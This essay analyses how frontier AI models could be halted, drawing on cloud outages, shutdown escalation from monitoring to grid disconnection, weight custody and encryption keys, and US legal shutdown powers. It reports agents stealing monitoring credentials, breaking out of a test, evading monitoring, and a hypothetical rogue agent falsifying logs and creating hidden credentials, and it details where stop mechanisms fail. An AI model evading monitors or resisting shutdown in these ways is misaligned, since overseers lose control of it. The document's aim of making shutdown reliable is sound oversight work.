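The models kept answering at first. Servers could handle requests without the control plane, but they relied on it to look up one another's network addresses, and their stored copies of those addresses took about 20 minutes to expire. For part of that time, the models were running on machines that engineers could no longer manage. OpenAI promised to make its servers less dependent on the control plane, which should mean fewer outages but would also let a model run longer without supervision. It also promised "break-glass" access, an emergency way into the control plane that works under any load. Anyone who might have to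 halt a model should want this emergency access in place before the servers become more independent.

AWS had a similar problem on a larger scale on the night of 19 October 2025. Two copies of a program that maintains network addresses interfered with each other and left a blank address for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in Northern Virginia. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depends on that database and must keep renewing a lease on each machine. Without a lease, the software cannot start virtual servers on that machine or change the state of existing ones. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the leases gradually expired, while virtual servers already running stayed healthy.

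Shutting down a virtual server is a change of state, so a shutdown command might have had no effect on some machines that night. Others evidently did shut down, because AWS mentions servers that had been "terminated during the event". Correcting the address at 2:25 am didn't solve the problem, because so many machines then needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers finished restoring the leases at 5:28 am, 5 hours 40 minutes after the trouble began. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

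Customers also had trouble reaching the controls. For about an hour and a half, many could not sign in to AWS's management console, including some trying to manage servers in other regions. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case, so a deployer whose emergency plan was to file an urgent ticket could not have done so. AWS had moved its support centre to another region, as planned, but a system that looks up account details returned wrong information and blocked legitimate customers.

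Someone with a direct login to the virtual server might still have been able to end the model's program from inside the server. An inventory of controls should list such logins separately from the console, since they can still work when the console fails.

### Cutting the network also cuts off the operators

On 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer's routine maintenance command disconnected all the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook had a tool meant to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021). The address servers, which other computers use to find Facebook, were still working, but they were programmed to stop advertising their own location if they lost contact with the data centres, so nobody outside could find them either.

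Facebook's engineers lost their normal network access and the separate "out-of-band" connection meant for emergencies. Many of their internal tools also failed because they used the same address system. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but strict physical security slowed them. The routers were also deliberately hard to modify, even for someone inside the building. The services were offline for more than six hours.

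This outage is encouraging evidence about how quickly a model could be halted, since a single command took one of the world's largest networks offline almost at once. But whoever isolates a data centre may no longer be able to see what the machines inside are doing. An agent whose program and model are both in the building could keep working, with access to any data stored there. Before cutting the network, the operator should therefore check that someone on site can reach the machines without it.

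Facebook judged that its tight security was worth the slower recovery, which is probably the right choice for a company worried about intruders. A company that also worries about its own models could keep the tight security and station someone on site with the authority and training to act.

### Switches that engineers build in advance

When Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025, Google already had a switch for dealing with the failure. Every request to Google Cloud passes through a system that checks whether the customer has permission and enough quota. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added a new kind of quota check to this system, along with a "red-button" to turn the check off. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and the system began to crash repeatedly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025),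 posted by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's report.

Google's engineers knew the cause within 10 minutes. They had the red-button ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40. In some large regions, so many copies of the checking system then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed, and the Iowa region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully.

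Anyone setting a deadline for a halt can use forty minutes as a reference point. A well-staffed company took that long to apply a switch it had already built for exactly this piece of software, with nobody disputing the decision. Halting a model that has no such switch will probably take longer, although blocking requests for one model may be a simpler change.

As a remedy, Google said it would redesign the checking system to "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for reliability, but a host may use the same kind of check to block an account or a model. If that check fails open, an outage could restore access. Google did not list the checks it planned to change. A developer relying on a host's block should ask what happens to it when the checking system fails.

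A fault in another shared system on 27 February 2026 had the opposite effect. All Gemini models on Google's cloud platform depend on one safety-filtering service. After a faulty change to its settings, customers got error messages from every Gemini model for up to 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). The errors didn't affect every request, but they suggest that Google could use the filter to stop every Gemini model on that platform without finding each server. The fault also disrupted the AI customer-support agent, which runs on Gemini.

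### Losing the tools for the response

People arranging a halt also need to talk to one another, and email can fail. On 12 November 2026, a hidden defect in Windows made many of the gateway servers for Microsoft's email service stop responding. Microsoft (2026) attributes the timing to planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams (its chat and meetings product) and the busiest part of the North American day. Its systems automatically moved traffic away from the failed servers, but *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a containment system also failed. The email outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026).

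The affected services included Teams, the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, the security product Defender, and Intune, which companies use to manage employees' computers. If a deployer had planned to spot a misbehaving agent with Defender, remove its program through Intune and email the developer, all three steps could have failed on the same day.

Google's June 2025 outage also took down its status page, so customers got no notice there for about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A halt plan should include phone numbers, and people should keep a copy of the plan somewhere that does not depend on any company named in it.

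### Keeping the stop path separate

The outages differ in their causes, but in most of them a repair or a warning depended on something that had already failed.

| Outage | What failed | Could operators get in? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Main network, then address system | No; engineers had to travel to the data centres | More than 6 hours |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Kubernetes control plane | No, in most large clusters | 80 minutes from finding the cause to the first cluster; 4 h 22 min to the last |
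| Google Cloud, June 2025 | System that checks every request | Google's engineers could; many customers' requests failed | 40 minutes to apply the switch; up to 2 h 40 min in Iowa |
| AWS, October 2025 | Database address, then server management and sign-in | Partly | 5 h 40 min for server leases; about 14.5 hours in all |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, February 2026 | Shared safety filter | Yes | 1 h 58 min |
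| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Email gateway servers | Not reported | Almost 24 hours for email |

A backup adds little protection if it can fail for the same reason as the main control. Suppose a company has two ways of stopping a model, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail about once in 400 attempts. But if both depend on a sign-in service that is unavailable 4 per cent of the time, both will fail at least once in 25. The October 2025 AWS outage showed how easily such a dependency can go unnoticed. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, were unable to use some credentials in every region because the software checked them in Northern Virginia, where the outage occurred.

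An agent could exploit the same weakness deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. If one set of credentials opens the monitoring tool, the control plane and the emergency shutdown, an agent needs to steal only that set to get into all three.

A separate stop path needs its own credentials, a network connection that does not run through the system being stopped, and management software that the model and its agents cannot reach. It might consist of a hardware key in a safe, a mobile-data link to the power controls in the server racks, and a technician who knows which racks to turn off. The host will usually have to supply the link and the technician, because a developer that rents machines rarely controls the building.

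A developer could also make a model stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. AWS's virtual servers kept running after their machines' leases expired, but a model server could instead shut itself down if it had not received a signed renewal in the past ten minutes. The operators could then halt the model by letting the renewals lapse, even if they had lost access to the control plane. However, any long fault in the renewal system would also stop the model for every customer. That risk seems acceptable for a test of dangerous capabilities, but hard to justify for a model that hospitals depend on. The safeguard would also fail against an agent that could forge renewals or change the software on the server.

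### A host that stopped a customer by mistake

Hosts can also trigger their controls by accident. In early 2023, Google staff left a setting blank in an internal tool while setting up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. As a result, the system gave the private cloud a one-year term that nobody knew about, and deleted it in May 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), UniSuper received no warning because Google sends one only when a customer asks for a deletion.

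The private cloud occupied two zones, an arrangement meant to protect customers if either one failed, but the deletion removed it from both. UniSuper's backups survived, including some with Google in the same region. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reported that UniSuper's online services were still inaccessible for nine days. Two years later, Google mistakenly suspended Railway's account, which did less lasting damage because the suspension deleted nothing.

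A developer could lose a model service in the same way, so it should not keep its only emergency tools in the account that runs the model. The incident is also a reason not to use deletion to halt a model, because it slowed the customer's recovery yet still left copies that somebody could restore. Google's safeguards against accidental deletion, including warnings, human checks and periods when a customer can reverse it, are valuable in normal use but would delay an emergency halt. Suspending the account or turning off the servers avoids most of these safeguards.

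### From monitoring to the electricity grid

If an operator cannot stop a model through software, somebody may have to disconnect it physically. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
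| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel companies to cut its network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | Many private companies must act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
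| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In the paper's hypothetical case of a rogue agent in a leased data centre, several controls fail at once. Monitoring fails because the logs are falsified, and the developer has no way under its licence to shut the model down. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't work because it has created others under its owner's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The agent disguises the payments it takes from its victims as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it.

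The remaining option is the data-centre operator. A court could order it to act, but that would take time. If a carrier cut one of the building's internet links, others might still work, and the building would probably have generators to use if its grid power were cut.

Colgan and colleagues identify four ways in which the upper responses could fail and leave only the grid. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, someone or something may have compromised its systems, or the people responsible may not agree in time that the AI is out of control. The paper argues that a capable AI would try to make all four happen at once by deceiving or coercing the people who could stop it.

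There is some evidence that the most basic controls can fail. Agents in tests have shown signs of evading monitoring, and they have used credentials that their operators didn't know about, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The concern that an AI could manipulate a data-centre operator or a government official into leaving it running rests on reasoning about what such a system might do. It deserves some weight in planning because the precautions, such as requiring two people to confirm that an alarm is false, take little effort.

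### Why leaving the grid may not stop the computers

The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, and disconnection from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". The paper argues that current proposals mostly address who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. Officials might not know which building to disconnect, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and the sites that can run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

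Even a lawful order might have little effect on the machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Governments have come to rely on data centres' ability to stay on without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

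A failure at a London data centre used by Google Cloud shows what it takes to turn off such a site's computers. At 6:53 am on 20 October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the site's only active grid feed. Another feed was disconnected for repairs but was still live up to the open switch. The generator controller registered this as a healthy supply and did not start the generators. A standby controller failed in the same way because it ran the same program and used the same sensors. Batteries powered the building for a few minutes, and at 7:00 am every machine in the affected zone lost power, according to Google Cloud.

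Cutting the grid connection stopped the computers within minutes only because the generators also failed, which a utility can't normally arrange. The building's operator can prevent the generators from starting and disconnect the batteries, so the fourth rung deserves much more preparation than the sixth. The fourth rung also avoids the main legal problem if the operator is willing and its contract allows it to act. Under CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI, the operator would first need OpenAI's request or a binding order.

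The London outage also shows that work can move or resume after a power cut. Google's Dataflow service, which processes large batches of data, began sending new jobs to other zones within about a minute. Jobs already in the failed zone recovered when the power returned. Until then, customers could not cancel them because the machines that would have received the request were off. If one of those jobs had been a misbehaving agent, the power cut would only have paused it, and new copies might have started elsewhere before anyone noticed. An operator should therefore turn off automatic failover before cutting the power, and keep the restarted machines off the network until someone has removed the agent's jobs.

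More generally, the paper cautions that some agents seem able to move themselves quickly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. But many such agents still depend on a frontier model running somewhere else, so blocking access to that model could stop an agent that nobody can locate. This would not help if the agent could switch to another model or had copied that model's weights.

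### Comparing the four kinds of shutdown

Axios points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". The options below apply to one site or service at a time. The speeds are rough estimates based on the outages and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

| Method | Speed | Certainty | Effect on other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Minutes to hours if the control plane works; longer if operators are locked out | Good on known routes; none for copies elsewhere | Little, beyond users of that model |
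| Isolate the network | Seconds for a link the operator controls; perhaps days if a court must compel several carriers | Blocks outside harm if no link is missed; computing can continue inside | Severe for everyone using the same links |
| Shut the facility | Minutes once the operator agrees | High for that site, if generators and batteries are off too | Severe for everyone in the building, with some effect on other sites |
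| Cut grid power | Physically quick, but slow to order lawfully | Low while backup power lasts | Severe if it works; generator costs and less protection if it does not |

Network isolation is harder than it looks because the internet is designed to route traffic around failed connections. In June 2026, a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi led to an emergency power shutdown of some of Google's network equipment. Google redirected traffic through other cities, and customers stayed online, although their connections were slower and at times lost some data in transit. An agent running in a well-connected building would stay online in the same way unless someone cut every link.

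Shutting a facility can hurt customers whose work runs elsewhere. When the London site failed, so much work moved to Google's neighbouring zones that they ran short of capacity, and some of their customers got errors. Recovery was also slow. Grid power was back in the computer halls at 8:20 am, but Google delayed restoring services while it repaired storage devices that had lost power without warning. Nearly all the virtual servers were working again by 1:08 pm, about six hours after they went off. An orderly shutdown that gave machines a few minutes to save their data might have shortened the recovery, but it would also have given a hostile agent more time to act.

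Restarting too fast is also dangerous. During Facebook's outage, its data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than normal, and engineers worried that a sudden return of traffic could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes. They brought services back gradually, following a procedure they had practised in drills.

For an ordinary fault in a model, these drawbacks are a strong reason to keep trying the software controls. But if an agent is breaking into hospitals' computer systems, it makes more sense to prepare the next measure while attempting the current one, as OpenAI's engineers did when they tried three ways back into their clusters at once. The developer should call the host's data-centre staff as soon as the first stop command fails, so that someone is already beside the right machines if the second fails too.

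## Who holds the weights and what survives a shutdown

Claude Fable 5 was off for nearly three weeks in June 2026 and came back as the same model. Anthropic had ended access to it, but the weights survived, so the companies could run it again as soon as the government allowed.

If a company withdraws a model because it is dangerous, its surviving files are a risk. An intruder could steal them, or an automatic recovery system could load them onto a new server. To ensure the model can't run again, somebody has to delete every usable copy or make it unreadable, which is much harder than refusing requests.

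### Where the copies are

A developer that uses a host typically stores its model there as an encrypted file. The developer may also keep copies in other regions, closer to customers. AWS ties each of its main encryption keys to one region, so a developer with copies in five regions may have five keys to disable. Backup systems may make more copies.

A busy service also has many copies of the weights in its chips' memory at once. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling their layout in memory, describes ways to steal these copies without touching the software that serves the model. For example, another customer of the same data centre might reach a chip's memory over a shared management network or through the fast links that connect chips.

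Customers also make fine-tuned versions, which may inherit a fault from the original. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, AWS stores the versions that customers make on Bedrock and by default encrypts them with keys that only AWS controls. A customer can instead use its own key, which it can revoke at any time to cut off Bedrock's access to the model. But a copy of that model can have a different key, so revoking only the first key might leave the copy working.

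Some copies of the weights stay with the developer. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though he expected this to become less common.

| Copy | Who can normally delete it | Best evidence that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own files, including laptops | Developer | Its storage records and a search of its machines |
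| Host's storage, in every region | Developer on rented servers; host on a managed service | Deletion records, or proof that nobody has the key |
| Chip memory | Whoever can stop the server | A record that the machine lost power |
| Backups | Whoever runs the backup system | The backup system's records |
| Fine-tuned versions | Customer; the host that stores them | Deletion records from both |
| Isolated government network | Government or its contractor | A signed certificate, or an inspection if the government allows one |
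| Stolen or published copies | Whoever has them | None |

On Bedrock, Anthropic cannot enter the accounts that hold its models, so it would have to take AWS's word that a copy was gone.

### What counts as proof of deletion

A customer who deletes a file from cloud storage cannot inspect the drives to confirm the file is gone. Cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to erase data from this kind of storage, according to a 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* from NIST, the US standards agency. The owner destroys the encryption key and leaves the unreadable file where it is. This usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the file.

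Cryptographic erase works only if the weights were already encrypted when they were stored and the owner destroys every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party. It does not erase an unencrypted copy that an engineer saved elsewhere. NIST has since published the final guidelines, which clarify when this method may be acceptable for keys managed outside the storage system. A developer that keeps its own key for files on a host's machines would need to check that guidance.

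NIST's draft includes a sample certificate for recording what was erased. A host could attach the key service's logs and the deletion tool's completion report. These would be good evidence that one copy was erased, but they could not show that no others existed. OpenAI, for example, at first overlooked a saved version of its research model when it shut the model down in July 2026.

A host's promise is weaker evidence than its records. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, reported that several providers advertising zero data retention did not provide it, and that the model marketplace OpenRouter had removed 125 such endpoints. Those promises were about prompts, but a promise to delete weights would be just as hard for an outsider to check.

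Weights in chip memory are easier to remove because they are lost when the power goes off. But a server that restarts normally will load them again, so the developer should disable the key before the host restarts the machines.

### Hardware that releases a key only to approved software

A developer can keep some control over weights on another company's machines by encrypting them and keeping the key. But the chips need the unencrypted weights to compute an answer. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area of the hardware that the host's staff and software cannot read.

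Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in the host's storage.
2. The host starts an agreed program inside the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, a step known as attestation. The statement includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this program can read.
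4. A key service checks the statement. If the software is on the approved list, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator of the machines can still power them off, block their network or refuse to start the program. The developer can also prevent the next launch by refusing to release the key, so either company can block a restart. Fine-tuned models can add a third party. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) considers small fine-tuned add-ons in a third-party cloud, where the add-on's owner and the client hold different secrets and must each approve the machine.

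Papers disagree about how well confidential computing protects weights in chip memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected whenever they are in the chips' memory or crossing the links between chips. *CloakLM* argues that confidential computing mainly protects data in transit, and that an attacker could still rebuild a model from weights in memory. A developer should ask for test results on the exact chips it plans to use.

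NVIDIA excludes several dangers from its security claims, including physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, and a dishonest administrator at the key service. Attestation covers the software only as it was at launch, so an agent that later used a flaw to take over the program might not change the signed statement.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and the choice affects who can halt the model.

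The most convenient option is the host's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. The developer can disable the key there in moments. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, change the key's policy and decrypt them. The developer also has to trust the host not to decrypt the weights itself.

A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps one hosted by a different cloud company. That removes the risk from policy changes in the host's system, and the developer could still refuse to release keys if an intruder controlled its account with the host. But the developer has to build a secure service that checks attestations correctly, and protect a connection that now crosses the internet.

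The third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it out. This protects best against theft, but the developer then has no key to withhold. The developer would need to build another stop mechanism into the program before handing it over.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to decrypt the weights. Someone would then have to connect the service before the model could be restarted, but a model that was already running would keep running.

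### Permission that expires

Disabling an encryption key often does nothing to a machine that has already used it. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual server. The server's hardware holds a working key while the disk is attached, so disabling the main key has no immediate effect, but the next attempt to attach the disk fails. Similarly, a model whose weights are already in memory might run for weeks until something restarts it.

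If servers had to keep renewing their permission to run such a model, the developer could stop it by refusing renewals, though not at once. Suppose the model runs on 600 servers, each permission lasts an hour, and the servers renew at evenly spread times. If the developer stops granting renewals at noon, about 300 servers will still be running the model at 12:30, and the last will stop just before 1 pm.

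A failed key service would halt a healthy model in the same gradual way. A 20-minute outage would stop the 200 servers due to renew in that time, and an hour-long outage would stop all 600.

Servers can reduce both problems by requesting a renewal well before their current permission expires. A server that gets a signed refusal stops at once, while one that gets no reply continues until its permission expires.

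| Permission lasts | Server requests renewal every | Longest delay after a refusal | Longest delay with no reply | Outage that stops no servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 60 minutes | Up to 59 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | Up to 9 minutes |

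With one-hour permissions and a request every minute, an ordinary halt takes about a minute and the model keeps running through most short outages. But someone who controlled the network could block the refusals, and the model would then run for up to an hour. Ten-minute permissions would reduce that to ten minutes but cause more accidental shutdowns.

AWS already sells a product, External Key Store, that works partly like this. Customers keep their main keys on their own equipment, outside AWS, connected to AWS through a program that it calls "effectively a kill switch you control". Turning the program off blocks new requests to encrypt or decrypt. Services that already have a working key continue until the customer deactivates them or the stored key expires. For Amazon's file storage, expiry can take a few minutes.

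AWS discourages most customers from keeping their encryption keys on their own equipment. If that equipment fails or takes longer than about 250 milliseconds to respond, services that depend on the keys may fail too, and the customer may be unable to start new servers. A manager of the AWS product that allows this arrangement compared it to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS has a commercial interest in keeping customers' keys on its own service, but the warning is reasonable. AWS commits to 99.999 per cent availability for its standard key service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A company whose own key service was available 99.9 per cent of the time would be without keys for almost nine hours a year.

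### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, is the source of the security levels that AI companies use for weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by ability and estimated how feasible 38 kinds of attack would be for each group. From this they developed five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5.

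SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL3 should stop criminal gangs or insiders. SL4 and SL5 are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and SL5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and data, but running one in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief could also use the model without its developer's monitoring or restrictions. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a short document.

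RAND's security levels measure resistance to theft and don't show whether anyone can halt the model. RAND excluded availability and the response to a theft from its scope. SL4 and SL5 in effect require the key to stay inside the protected hardware, which rules out the simplest way for a developer to prevent a restart. A company aiming for those levels should design the renewal check alongside the protections they require.

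The top levels also require protection against physical attacks, which NVIDIA's documentation excludes from the scope of its confidential computing. A host that relied on this technology alone would fall short of SL4. Guards, cameras and locked racks would make a physical attack harder.

### What companies have built since

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 is a set of principles, not evidence that Claude runs this way on every host. Cohere, another AI developer, now offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that a customer does not have to trust. Some of the underlying code is closed, so customers still have to trust the companies that supply it. Intel runs the service that checks attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. That makes Intel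 one more company whose failure might prevent a launch.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later.

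OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The version that outsiders can try is much less convincing. It runs in one ordinary program with made-up hardware evidence, and its 91 checks test only the logic (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard also could not detect an attacker who had extracted a signing key from a real chip, because the signatures would still be valid.

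The customers this standard is meant for may be the least willing to accept it. The Pentagon objected to the possibility that Anthropic could switch off Claude, and a permission that Anthropic had to renew would have given the company that power. A government could run the renewal service itself and still halt its own copies quickly, but the developer would then have no more control than it has now.

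Recent break-ins show why weights need some kind of custody. Nanos and colleagues listed breaches in November 2026 at Fireworks and Lightning AI, which both run AI models for other companies, but did not report that anyone had stolen weights. Even perfect custody of weights would leave other secrets exposed, because the methods for building a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal those methods, and someone who had them could still train a similar model after the original weights were destroyed.

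### Freezing or destroying a dangerous model

After a serious incident, some people will want to destroy the weights. Any remaining copy could be stolen, and a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to use it again. If the model tried to copy itself, keeping the weights could look reckless.

Investigators may need a copy of the weights to reproduce the fault, find its cause and check whether newer versions share it. A court may also want one to test the developer's explanation. If a thief or an escaped agent already has the weights, destroying the official copies would leave defenders unable to study the model they were trying to stop.

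In most cases the best first step is to freeze the model by disabling its encryption key, which makes the stored weights unreadable until the key is enabled again. Deleting the key would make the loss permanent. Camunda's *Key state behavior* documents the same difference for a hosted business product, which becomes inaccessible when a customer disables its key and whose data can never be recovered if the customer permanently deletes the key. AWS takes 7 to 30 days to delete a key, according to the software company Pega's guidance for customers. Nobody can use the key during that time, but its owner can cancel the deletion.

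Anyone who can turn the key back on can end the freeze, so the developer should require two people to approve that step. Investigators can work with one copy on machines that have no network connection. The developer should also set a date for deciding whether to destroy that copy, so that it isn't kept indefinitely by default.

If the same key protects both the weights and the logs of what the model did, destroying that key would erase the evidence too. The companies should store logs under a different key and suspend any automatic deletion, such as the 30-day limit on many prompt records, as soon as an incident begins.

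Cutting the power erases any evidence in memory that the agent's software has not already saved. On an ordinary server, the host might be able to copy the memory first. Confidential computing prevents this by blocking the debugging tools an investigator would use. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* presents a related feature as a benefit to users, whose queries could not be seen by the provider or obtained by subpoena. That privacy is valuable to ordinary customers, but it could leave investigators unable to find out what an agent did. A developer that uses such hardware should have the agent's software save an encrypted record outside the protected area as it runs, and agree with customers beforehand on who can open it.

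The host should not leave a dangerous agent running while people collect evidence. If the agent is still breaking into hospital systems, the host should cut it off, even though whatever is in memory will be lost. The key service's own log will usually survive, and the companies should keep that log at least as long as the frozen weights, because it would show whether anyone used the key to decrypt the weights again.

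## What governments can order and which company must obey

In June 2026 the US government got two Claude models switched off worldwide by sending their developer an order under export controls. No law had been written for that purpose. Several bills introduced in Congress since then would create an explicit shutdown power, but none had become law by early December. The bills differ on who may give the order, what that official must find first, which company must obey, and whether anyone must build the means to comply in advance.

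### Export control, the power the government has used

The government did not publish the legal basis for its June order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the Commerce Department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

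The legal argument is about what Anthropic was exporting. The weights fit the regulations best, since they are technology that someone could carry abroad. But customers who send prompts to a model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could instead have been controlling the model's answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and some answers might contain such information. That would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

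The hardest claim to defend is that using a model from abroad is an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers. No court decided the question in June, because Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls 18 days later.

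Rozenshtein also objects that the letter was "standardless". No published rule defined how dangerous a model had to be before the government could stop it, so outsiders had no standard for judging either side's account. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow technique that revealed minor vulnerabilities which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

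A company that receives such a letter also has few ways to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so the company can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

The letter went to Anthropic, although AWS was operating the models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS removed them at Anthropic's request, so nobody had to establish whether the order bound AWS too. The regulations forbid anyone from servicing an export they know is unlawful, so if access to a model counts as an export, AWS would have run a legal risk by continuing to offer the models. The regulations did not require either company to have a way of complying.

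Around the same time, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The reviews are voluntary, so they give officials information about a model but no power to halt it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) has a sponsor from each party in the House of Representatives: Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, so drafting began before the public knew of the incident.

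The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
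- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these require no harm, which is a low threshold. But the incident must already have happened, so the secretary could not act on a warning of one.

The incident must also have occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode qualified. The secretary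 might therefore have had no power to issue an order in the best-known case of AI agents escaping control.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill places its duties on developers. But the bill's text covers any company that operates an AI model or a system containing it, sells access to it through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The model must have cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices.

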